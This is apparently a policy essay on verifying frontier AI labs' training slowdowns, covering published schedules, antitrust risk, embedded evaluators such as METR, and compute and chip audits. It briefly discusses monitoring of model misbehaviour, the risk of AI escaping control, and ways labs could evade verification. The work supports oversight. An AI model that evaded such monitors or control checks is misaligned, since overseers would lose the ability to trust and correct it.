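Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and plays down the company's willingness to pay for safety. This counts against the simple charge that the warnings are mainly aimed at investors, because one would then expect the prospectus to be the most alarming thing Anthropic has written. But it supports Tegmark's version of the charge, in which the company tells different audiences different things.

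The incidents were real. Hugging Face detected the worst of them itself and had no reason to help OpenAI with its advertising. Anthropic has also shown that it will sometimes accept a commercial loss on principle. In February it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose it chose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. The refusal makes Anthropic's general sincerity more plausible, but it is little evidence about pacing because it concerned what the models may do, not how fast they improve.

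The second charge is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules of its industry to suit itself. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that the regulation Amodei wants would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. The Future of Life Institute instead accuses the company of weakening regulation. It says that Anthropic refused to back California's 2024 AI safety bill until legislators removed key provisions, and that a draft federal bill leaked from Anthropic this October would have weakened the states' efforts.

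Both could be true, because the ideal rule for a dominant company would be heavy enough to trouble small rivals but light enough not to trouble the company itself. The leaked draft is the best evidence, because it shows what Anthropic wanted when it didn't expect the public to be reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill at all, given how much state law it would have overridden. Mowshowitz wants strong regulation, so this is a serious criticism, but the draft is not the tough law that would crush Anthropic's competitors.

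One way to test a proposed rule for regulatory capture is to ask which labs it would burden most. Security requirements and embedded evaluators cost roughly the same for a large lab as for a small one, so they weigh more on the small one. Amodei has asked for these, but also for a waiting period for models with significantly greater capabilities. The waiting period is harder to explain as capture because it would burden whichever labs are ahead, currently including Anthropic.

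The July statement's vague wording suited the companies well, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape it, according to Axios. The statement therefore shouldn't be treated as an independent demand that the companies then chose to accept.

The third charge is that the leading labs want a slowdown to protect their lead. The technology journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols, quoted by Tangermann, suspects that the big US companies hope a slowdown will stop lesser rivals from catching up, and that it would save OpenAI money on research. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, reports similar theories from cynics, including one that the labs had run out of computing power.

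A slowdown can protect a leading lab's advantage or erase it, depending on its form. Suppose one lab is two months ahead of another. If both halve their speed, the follower will need four months to reach the leader's present level, so the leader can sell the better product for twice as long. If the rule instead caps capability, the leader has to wait at the cap while the follower catches up. OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence are caps, so they would be a poor way for OpenAI to protect a lead. Outsiders should be more suspicious when a leading lab asks for a general speed limit.

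A wish to save money doesn't convincingly explain Anthropic's calls for pacing, because the company has about $249 billion and has just sold more shares than it planned to. That explanation is also hard to reconcile with the argument that the labs are spending too much on growth to be sincere. OpenAI may be in a different position, but its finances aren't public.

A shortage of chips is more plausible. Anthropic is unlikely to have paid a premium for $5.0 billion of short-term compute if it had plenty to spare, and postponing a pretraining run frees many chips for customers or other research. If the company was still renting at a premium in December, savings on rented compute may have covered the cost of part of the six-week delay. The fourth-quarter accounts should show how much it rented, but probably not how it used the chips.

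## What a development schedule would contain and what publishing it would cost

Only a lab's own plans can show how it intended to use its chips. After the summer's slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions. A lab could make its pacing predictable by publishing a development schedule and recording every departure from it.

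### What a schedule would record

The schedule would need an entry for every large training run, written before the run begins. "Large" could mean any run that takes more than 5% of the lab's chips. Each entry would give:

- the planned start and end of the run, a range for its compute, and the number of staff assigned to it
- the dates when the lab expects the chips and the training method to be ready
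- the date when staff may first use the model for ordinary work, and the date when they may first use it for AI research
- the earliest date when customers could get the model
- the safety condition for each step, and who decides whether the lab has met it
- a log of every change, with its date, the old and new plans, and the reason

The schedule would also have to account for the rest of the lab's compute, because chips taken off one project usually go to another. OpenAI published good evidence of this in September. In the week after it restricted Astra on 7 August, the chips assigned to Astra-class RL fell by 59.2%, but those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the combined compute and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI may still have slowed down, since work on weaker models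 probably contributes less to the next frontier model. But anyone who saw only Astra's entry would have greatly overestimated the slowdown.

### Reading a six-week delay from an invented entry

Suppose a lab publishes a schedule entry for its next model on 1 March 2027. The training run will take 2 to 3 × 10²⁷ calculations and 60 staff. On 24 May, the lab changes the dates in the entry.

| Step | March plan | May plan | Later by | Safety condition |
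|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts | 7 June | 19 July | 6 weeks | Hired attackers fail to copy a set of dummy weights |
| Pretraining ends | 13 September | 11 October | 4 weeks | No failed safety test during the run |
| First internal use | 4 October | 1 November | 4 weeks | Monitoring catches 95% of planted misbehaviour |
| First use in AI research | 18 October | 15 November | 4 weeks | Outside evaluators approve the alignment tests |
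| Earliest release | 6 December | 6 December | No change | Outside tests for hacking and biological risks are complete |

The lab explains in the log that it needs time to fix its security because hired attackers copied the dummy weights on 20 May. The training method has been ready since 17 May, but the chips won't arrive until 14 June, a week after the planned start. The lab will also use a sixth more chips than planned to finish the run in 12 weeks instead of 14.

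The lab could truthfully announce that it had delayed its next model by six weeks for security reasons. Readers of the entry would also know that the late chips would have delayed the model by a week anyway, so security added only five weeks. They would see that the extra chips make up two weeks, so the model starts helping with AI research only four weeks late.

Customers don't wait any longer than planned, because the lab has kept its release date by cutting the time between the end of pretraining and release from 12 weeks to eight. Much of the RL and safety testing happens in that period, so a lab that delayed a run for safety may end up with less time to test the model.

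Anthropic's announcement in November gave only the equivalent of the table's first row, with months instead of dates.

### The goals and forecasts that labs have published

OpenAI's best-known dated goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. OpenAI announced the goal in autumn 2025, along with a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It says it has met the intern goal by its own measurements.

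OpenAI has also published something close to a change log. Its September post records that on 20 July the company shut down the service in which its models trained, then restored it with new restrictions, and that it restricted Astra on 7 August. But OpenAI didn't publish the plan that these events changed. It thinks labs should have to track their progress towards RSI publicly, which would show how far they have come but not what they intend to do next.

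Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a development schedule is a forecast. In March 2025 it told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a test for the forecast, which will have clearly failed if, by the start of July 2027, AI is obviously unable to automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs.

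Redwood's author had to guess at the probability Anthropic had in mind, because its statements ranged from "we expect" to "could". Anthropic had also made almost no predictions about what would happen on the way. The essay therefore supplies its own, mainly by compressing the timeline of another group's scenario. Research engineers would work 1.8 times as fast by March 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and AI would fully automate their work by December. This looks more like a baseline than anything Anthropic published, but Anthropic didn't write it. (The essay gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so that number is out of date.)

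None of these dates can serve as a baseline for a slowdown. A plan lists what a lab has decided to do, so the lab has to make a new decision to depart from it. A goal is a result the lab wants, and a forecast is a result it expects. Anthropic's forecast doesn't specify who will build powerful AI. If the company stopped training models tomorrow, the forecast might still come true because of OpenAI.

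OpenAI's goal concerns its own work but doesn't specify the steps toward it. The company could delay every training run by six weeks and still have its automated researcher by March 2028 if the research went well, or it could work as fast as possible and miss the date. A writer at The Information called the same dates a "very specific prediction", which is different from a goal. If the date passes without an automated researcher, a prediction was wrong, but a company may have missed its goal because it failed or because it chose to slow down.

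A forecast may also include the slowdown already. If Anthropic's forecasters assumed that safety work would delay the company by a few months, a delay of that length would not change their date.

### What publication would cost a lab

Rivals would read the schedule too. A lab that learned a competitor had planned a training run for June could hurry to start its own in May, or release a model just before the competitor's launch. Chinese labs would get the information without giving any in return.

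But dates and a compute range reveal far less than training methods do. Secrecy can also speed up a race, because a lab that can't see its rivals' plans may assume they are moving fast. The effect of publication probably depends on whether a lab would match its rivals' restraint or take advantage of it.

Research dates are also uncertain. Anthropic planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but late that year Amodei said only that it would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. A published schedule with the 2024 date would have been wrong within months.

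Plans can slip for ordinary reasons, but that is a better reason to publish date ranges than to publish nothing. A schedule that slips is still useful to outsiders if the lab logs the changes. After eight or ten entries, readers would know how late the lab's runs usually start and could allow for it.

More worryingly, public deadlines might make a lab hurry. Managers who have announced that a run will start on 7 June may start it that day with the security work half finished. A lab could reduce this pressure by publishing two dates for each step. The first would be the date it expects, which serves as the baseline, and the second would be a date before which it promises not to go ahead. The lab would only have to log a reason for missing the expected date, whereas starting too early would break its promise.

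Anthropic's shareholders could now sue if they lost money because of a schedule that turned out to be wrong. The risk seems manageable, because a 1995 US law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, gives listed companies some protection for forward-looking statements, including management's plans, if they come with meaningful warnings about what could change. The protection doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic had a good legal reason to keep its schedule private in October but has a weaker one now. OpenAI has been preparing its own offering, so it may face more legal risk from publishing a schedule than Anthropic does.

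The law doesn't protect statements about the past the way it protects forecasts, so a lab that logged a false reason for a delay would take a legal risk. That makes publishing the log riskier for the lab, but also makes the log more believable.

Investors might also punish a listed company for each delay it logged. Heath (2026) wrote in August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest RL run, that a public company that did the same would probably face "a strong market reaction". But Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay. That is only one case, and investors may be less forgiving of repeated delays.

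### How antitrust risk rises with agreement

The main US antitrust issue here is agreements between competitors, so a lab's legal risk depends heavily on whether it slows down alone. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, illustrates this with a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on that model, and other labs pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

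Labs face little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to pause, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. In September, subscribers to four AI services brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down, but not to a company choosing to do so for safety.

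A lab that publishes its own schedule is acting alone, but its rivals' responses could make publication look like part of a deal. In their lawsuit, the subscribers claim that the labs coordinated largely in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

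Public announcements have raised antitrust concerns before. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines and the company that distributed their fares, alleging that the airlines used advance notices of fare changes to negotiate with one another. A lab that changed its published dates whenever a rival did could attract the same suspicion.

An airline can legally publish its own timetable, but Kallay (2025), a Justice Department official, explained that airlines in international alliances would often break the law by coordinating schedules if the Department of Transportation couldn't grant them immunity.

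The antitrust risk increases if labs exchange plans privately. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists sharing competitively sensitive information among the main antitrust concerns, alongside limits on output. The risk also increases if each lab signs a separate contract with a common auditor that can trigger pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement between labs, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products.

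A formal agreement between labs to pause carries the most antitrust risk. Courts treat some agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal *per se*, meaning they don't consider the competitors' reasons. Even if a court did consider them, it might not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Companies that lose such cases may have to pay three times the damage they caused.

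Felstead points out that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties that make a pause effective are also evidence of an agreement. A plaintiff could even describe a conditional promise to delay a training run as an offer to collude.

An exemption looks unlikely for now. In September, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*), but the administration later dismissed the companies' request too, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

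Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and one noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But many wanted government guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The antitrust agencies were already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

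Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by requiring every frontier lab to publish a schedule, since companies aren't conspiring when they obey a law. Until then, antitrust law gives labs a good reason not to set dates together, but it is a much weaker excuse for a lab not to publish its own. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start providing more assurance about safety.

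### Four alternatives to publishing the schedule now

A lab could avoid many of these costs by proving something about its plans without publishing them straight away.

| Alternative | What it can prove | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential deposit with an evaluator or regulator | The plan existed before the delay | The whole plan to the holder, and a verdict to the public | The public has to trust the holder |
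| Cryptographic hash, opened later | Nobody has changed the plan since the lab published the hash | Nothing at first, then whatever the lab opens | The lab may not open it |
| Publication after a lag | How the lab's account of its plan compares with what it did | Old plans to everyone | The lab could edit the plan first |
| Capability or safety milestones | The lab met a condition before it went ahead | Thresholds and some test results | The lab may not have slowed down |

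Depositing a plan with a third party would be easiest for Anthropic, which already has evaluators in its offices and let METR see forecasts for a future model. The deposit would reveal nothing to rivals and should carry little antitrust risk, as long as the holder doesn't pass one lab's plans to another. Its value depends on how thoroughly the holder inspects the plan.

A lab can use a hash to show that it hasn't altered its schedule, without relying on a trusted holder. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, and changing a single date produces a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to write a second document that gives the same string. The lab publishes the string now and the schedule later, and anyone can run the function on the schedule to check that it gives the same string.

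The lab has to add a long random number to the schedule before hashing it, or a rival might be able to guess the contents. If the rival knew the format and was missing only the start date and the compute, it could try all 365 dates with each of 100 compute figures. An ordinary computer could make those 36,500 guesses in under a second. The lab could also hash each line separately, with a different random number for each, so that it could later reveal a start date and keep the compute secret.

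Hashes are easy to abuse if the lab can choose which ones to open. It could write ten schedules with different start dates, publish a hash of each, and later open only the one that makes its delay look longest. To prevent this, the lab would have to publish one hash each quarter in an agreed place and promise to open all of them by a fixed date. Even then, the hashes can't show that the lab ever meant to follow the plan.

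Publishing after a lag protects secrets because plans go out of date. If a lab releases a new model every 13 weeks, plans published six months late are two generations old. A lag may also reduce antitrust risk. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, asks the agencies to protect exchanges of data that is aggregated, anonymous or old enough. Schedules could qualify only by age, because readers need to know which lab each one belongs to. Adding a hash would stop the lab from editing its old plans before publishing them. But late publication gives governments no warning of what is coming.

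Milestones replace dates with conditions. Axios reported that Anthropic used them on a small scale this summer, when it moved teams to security, reliability and privacy work and set security exit criteria for each team. Amodei's proposal, reported by Ortutay, also sets a condition: it would block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A limit on pretraining loss would be another milestone.

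This approach needs no baseline, and it doesn't give managers a date to rush towards. It also fits the labs' stated reason for pacing better than a calendar does. A lab that meets every condition early doesn't have to slow down, which is fine if the conditions are strict enough to make the model safe. But people may not get the time they want to adapt to new models, and a lab may rewrite its conditions when they become inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its earlier thresholds.

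### Whether a published schedule is necessary or sufficient

A published schedule wouldn't be enough to prove that a lab had slowed down. The lab could inflate the baseline, leave out a run or log a false reason, and readers couldn't tell from the schedule alone.

A lab doesn't strictly need to publish its schedule either. A large and lasting slowdown would eventually show up in its capability scores. To verify a delay of a few weeks, outsiders need a plan that the lab recorded beforehand, but the lab could deposit that plan with evaluators and publish only its hash. This would harm the lab much less than immediate publication and would settle most arguments about when a training run was supposed to start.

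The public can object to a reckless plan in time only if it sees the dates before the lab acts on them. Immediate publication allows this, and none of the alternatives with smaller drawbacks fully does.

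## What verification would require

Someone with a lab's schedule still has to find out whether the lab followed it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying pacing commitments puts "the cart before the horse". Labs don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to verifying claims that a model is safe, but a claim to have postponed a training run is easier to check because labs keep records of the dates, chips and people involved.

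| Check | What it can confirm | What it misses | Does it exist now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own report | What the lab will say in public | Whatever the lab leaves out | Yes |
| Internal documents | What managers planned and decided, and when | Decisions that nobody wrote down | For a few evaluators |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowing | Whether the documents match what people did | Exaggeration that staff consider harmless | Yes |
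| Embedded evaluators | Whether different kinds of records agree | Whatever their contract excludes | Yes, at Anthropic |
| Compute records | How many chips each job used | The job's purpose, and chips missing from the records | The records exist, but outsiders rarely see them |
| Measurements on the chips | Whether a large run took place, even if the lab lies | Chips that nobody has declared | Mostly as research |

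### Documents and staff

Internal documents can change an evaluator's mind. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and METR interviewed key employees. For another review, published on 20 October 2026, METR read the private version of the company's August risk report, which included examples of worrying behaviour by models and described how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. These examples convinced METR that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. A lab's private account of a training delay could likewise differ from its public one.

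An evaluator can use interviews to check the documents. For example, they could separately ask a pretraining lead, a cluster manager and someone in finance when they first heard that the November training run had been canceled. If the person in finance knew in September, the lab would need to explain the safety reason it gave in November.

Whistleblowers are a weaker check on pacing. California's SB 53, a frontier AI safety law, gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. A pretraining engineer who thinks the company exaggerated a delay probably wouldn't get this protection, because neither the job nor the complaint fits those terms.

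### Embedded evaluators and the bank model

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison makes sense because banks, like AI labs, know far more about their own risks than outsiders do.

However, bank examiners have powers that Anthropic's evaluators lack. Federal examiners have a legal right to see an American bank's books, and the bank can't send them away. Their agencies can also order the bank to change its conduct. Anthropic's evaluators can't order the company to do anything, so they have to rely on publicity. They can publish their findings, while bank examiners generally keep theirs confidential.

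Even legal powers don't help if nobody uses them in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

### What Anthropic's evaluators may see and publish

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person METR team had begun to receive access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. The company encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment.

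Anthropic withholds three main kinds of information from METR's team: customer data, legally privileged communications, and the architecture of its models. It says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies and could leak the design by accident. METR did report two security incidents earlier this year, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Anthropic may still share details of an architecture if someone inside the company approves, and it keeps the six evaluators' work separate from the rest of METR.

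春夏冬 describes three tiers of evaluator:

- In the first, Anthropic decides what the evaluator sees and must approve anything it publishes.
- In the second, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories, but the evaluator can say whether it thought they were justified.
- In the third, the evaluator has similar publishing rights and can also observe training and safeguards from inside the company.

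Only METR is in the third tier. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. In an earlier pilot, SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions. Accenture will test models and safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. Hugging Face is in early talks.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. But it can remove individual facts, and according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic decides whether a fact falls into a category it may redact. Anthropic describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, so readers will probably get a verdict on a delay without the numbers behind it, though METR can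 at least say what access it had.

These terms are narrower than those for METR's heavily redacted November assessment, for which METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

First-tier evaluators would be little use in confirming a delay. If Anthropic has to approve what they publish, it could release a favourable finding and withhold an unfavourable one. A lab could avoid this by agreeing in advance that its evaluators will publish their findings on a fixed date, even if those findings are inconclusive.

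### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic asks that evaluators have expertise, independence, enough access to assess the risks, and freedom to publish. To count as independent, an evaluator must hold no equity in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. To verify pacing, an evaluator should also be able to choose its own questions and be hard to remove.

| Test | METR | Accenture |
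|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic pay for the work? | No, but it has given METR free tokens | Yes |
| Does the evaluator need Anthropic for anything else? | Yes, access for its research | Yes, a commercial partnership |
| Can it publish without approval? | Yes, apart from redactions | Its rights are more limited |
| Can it choose its questions? | Largely, but Anthropic has stopped one check | Unclear |
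| Can Anthropic end the arrangement? | Presumably | Presumably |

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it doesn't need Anthropic's fees. It has also been willing to criticise the company. In its October review, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but said this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic could have blocked that review but didn't redact any of it.

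Accenture is much less independent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In December 2025, the two companies had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Because Accenture sells services built on Claude, it has a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic, though its technical work may well be competent.

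Anthropic accepts that this is a problem. It would like a pooled fund or a government to pay evaluators eventually, but neither kind of funding exists yet. It has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

Whether a lab can dismiss its evaluators may matter more than whether it pays them. American banks pay fees that fund much of their own supervision, but they can't stop paying when they dislike a finding. Anthropic invited its evaluators voluntarily, and only a private contract limits its freedom to dismiss them. It could easily strengthen the arrangement by publishing the notice period and letting evaluators report until their last day. If the notice period were a year, the evaluators would still be there to check most delays.

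Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system as well as independence, and that their results are hard to compare if they use inconsistent methods. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### The records that would confirm a postponed run

Suppose a lab postpones a pretraining run on 40,000 chips by 42 days, from 23 November to 4 January. The delay frees 1.68 million chip-days (40,000 chips × 42 days). An evaluator has to confirm that the lab postponed the run and find out what it did with those chips in the meantime.

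To confirm the postponement, the evaluator would need records that distinguish a deliberate delay from an accidental one, such as cluster bookings, trial results and minutes of the decision. The original plan's edit history would show whether anyone changed the dates afterwards, and the training log would show when the run began.

To trace the freed chips, the evaluator would also need:

- job logs for every cluster, starting a month or two before the planned date
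- invoices from every cloud provider
- a list of large training jobs and saved models, in case the lab started much the same run under another name
- staff assignments and contracts for outsourced research

With these, the evaluator could draw up accounts for the 42 days, in millions of chip-days:

| Work | Planned | Actual | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the next model | 1.68 | 0 | −1.68 |
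| RL on the current model | 0.84 | 1.26 | +0.42 |
| Other capabilities research | 0.63 | 0.84 | +0.21 |
| Safety research and testing | 0.21 | 0.63 | +0.42 |
| Serving customers | 0.84 | 1.26 | +0.42 |
| Idle | 0 | 0.21 | +0.21 |
| Total | 4.20 | 4.20 | 0 |

The lab postponed the run and tripled its compute for safety, but it also moved 0.63 million chip-days, or 38% of the compute this freed, to other work on capabilities. Total compute for capabilities fell by a third, from 3.15 million to 2.10 million chip-days. It would have fallen by 53% if the lab had used none of the freed compute for capabilities.

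People could reasonably disagree about whether the extra RL counts as equivalent work, because it improves the current model but probably contributes less to the next one than pretraining would have. The evaluator should therefore publish the change in each category, at least as a rough percentage, and not just a verdict that the delay was "real".

The lab could cheat by labelling capabilities jobs as safety research. The evaluator can check for this by inspecting a random sample of the safety jobs, with larger jobs more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute in that category is mislabelled, the chance that 50 random draws all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes the evaluator can recognise a mislabelled job, which may be hard when the same experiment serves both purposes.

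Invoices help reveal chips that the lab leaves out of its logs. If the lab logged 100,000 chips over 42 days but cloud providers billed it for 115,000, the accounts would be missing 15,000 × 42 = 630,000 chip-days, enough for a serious research programme. Providers know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but usually not what the customer ran on them. They also have their own interests, as with Google, which rents chips to Anthropic and is both an investor in it and a competitor.

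METR's team is unusually well placed to check Anthropic's six-week delay. It arrived in mid-October, before the run's original start date, so it may have been able to see the plan in advance. But each of the exclusions in its access could limit the check. The minutes might include legal advice, the trial results might reveal the architecture, and records of how chips serve customers might contain customer data. Anthropic also stopped METR's earlier attempt to check how the company divided compute between capabilities and safety, and this example depends most on that check.

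### Measurements on the chips

Job logs and invoices come from the lab or from companies that do business with it. Measurements on the chips themselves would be harder to fake.

The simplest measurement is a cluster's power use. A large pretraining run keeps thousands of chips working in step, which produces a recognisable pattern in their power use and network traffic. But in reinforcement learning (RL), the model spends much of its time generating text, as it does when serving customers. A lab that moved chips from pretraining to RL would therefore be harder to catch this way than one that secretly continued pretraining.

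Recent Nvidia data-centre chips can produce a signed record of their firmware and security settings. The record helps show that nobody has tampered with the chip, but it doesn't show what a computing job is for.

Shavit (2023) proposes a more ambitious scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights during training. The lab would later give an inspector a record of the whole training run, and the inspector would repeat small parts of the run to check that they led to the saved snapshots. If a lab hid a run, its chips would have saved snapshots that didn't match any run it had reported.

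The inspector wouldn't have to check every chip. If a hidden run uses a share *f* of the chips and the inspector examines *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one of the run's chips is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*

A 95% chance of detecting a run takes 59 inspections if the run uses 5% of the lab's chips, and 299 if it uses 1%. These numbers barely depend on how many chips the lab owns, so the method would work for very large clusters. But it can't find a run on chips the lab never declared.

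*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that governments could eventually verify compliance, but that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined cheats. Nobody could therefore use a verification system like this for a lab's next delay, although the methods that rely on people are closer to being ready.

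### Verifying several labs at once

A joint slowdown needs common definitions as well as evaluators. Labs use different chips, so their chip-days aren't comparable. Evaluators would have to convert them into a common unit, such as the number of calculations performed. The labs would also have to agree on what counts as capabilities research. Otherwise one lab could report a 50% cut and another a 20% cut after making the same change.

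On 3 September five state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked for roughly this kind of agreement. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls on the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The labs would negotiate it together, and third parties could verify it independently. The legislators want it to last until progress on alignment and safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capabilities.

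The statement rightly calls for an agreement first, and then for evaluators to check it. But it proposes no measure, limit or date, and the joint negotiation it calls for would expose the labs to antitrust claims.

Later that month the labs did reach an agreement, but it didn't limit their speed. On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks each company for four layers of control:

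- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to put minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying the companies "will aim" to hold the board committee's review by then too.

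In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. It also doesn't require them to be embedded in the companies. A company could satisfy the accord by hiring an auditor for a short review of its controls, without showing the auditor any training plans.

Still, the accord could make pacing easier to verify later. Outside auditors would already be working at every major American lab, and a pacing agreement could expand the list of questions they investigate. It would help if Amazon joined as well, because Anthropic rents a great deal of computing power from Amazon, and Amazon's records would be an important check.

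### What state laws require

None of the three state laws regulates how fast a lab may develop AI, and the main duties they impose don't include publishing planned training dates or compute.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer must also publish a new model's release date, but only when it releases the model, so the public gets no advance notice. More usefully, large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Officials could learn about a model from these summaries before the public does, but they wouldn't learn when the next one will begin training.

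New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it will require safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 has similar rules and adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A lab can use SB 53 to make its own pacing promise enforceable. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into that framework, breaking the promise could violate California law. Anthropic could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and explain any material change within 30 days. The fine is tiny for a company of its size, but having to explain the change publicly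 would make it harder to drop the promise quietly.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Claiming a safety delay that never happened might well break this rule, but a merely flattering account probably wouldn't, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

States could go further by asking for planned training dates in the confidential summaries. Congress might prevent this by overriding state law, but Amodei argues, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to do more.

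### Verification between countries

Amodei's third step, an understanding with authoritarian governments, would be much harder to verify. A Chinese lab is unlikely to let an American evaluator work on site, and either government might help its own companies cheat. Amodei welcomes a new hotline for the US and China to report AI incidents to each other. It should help in an emergency, but neither side can use it to check how fast the other is developing AI.

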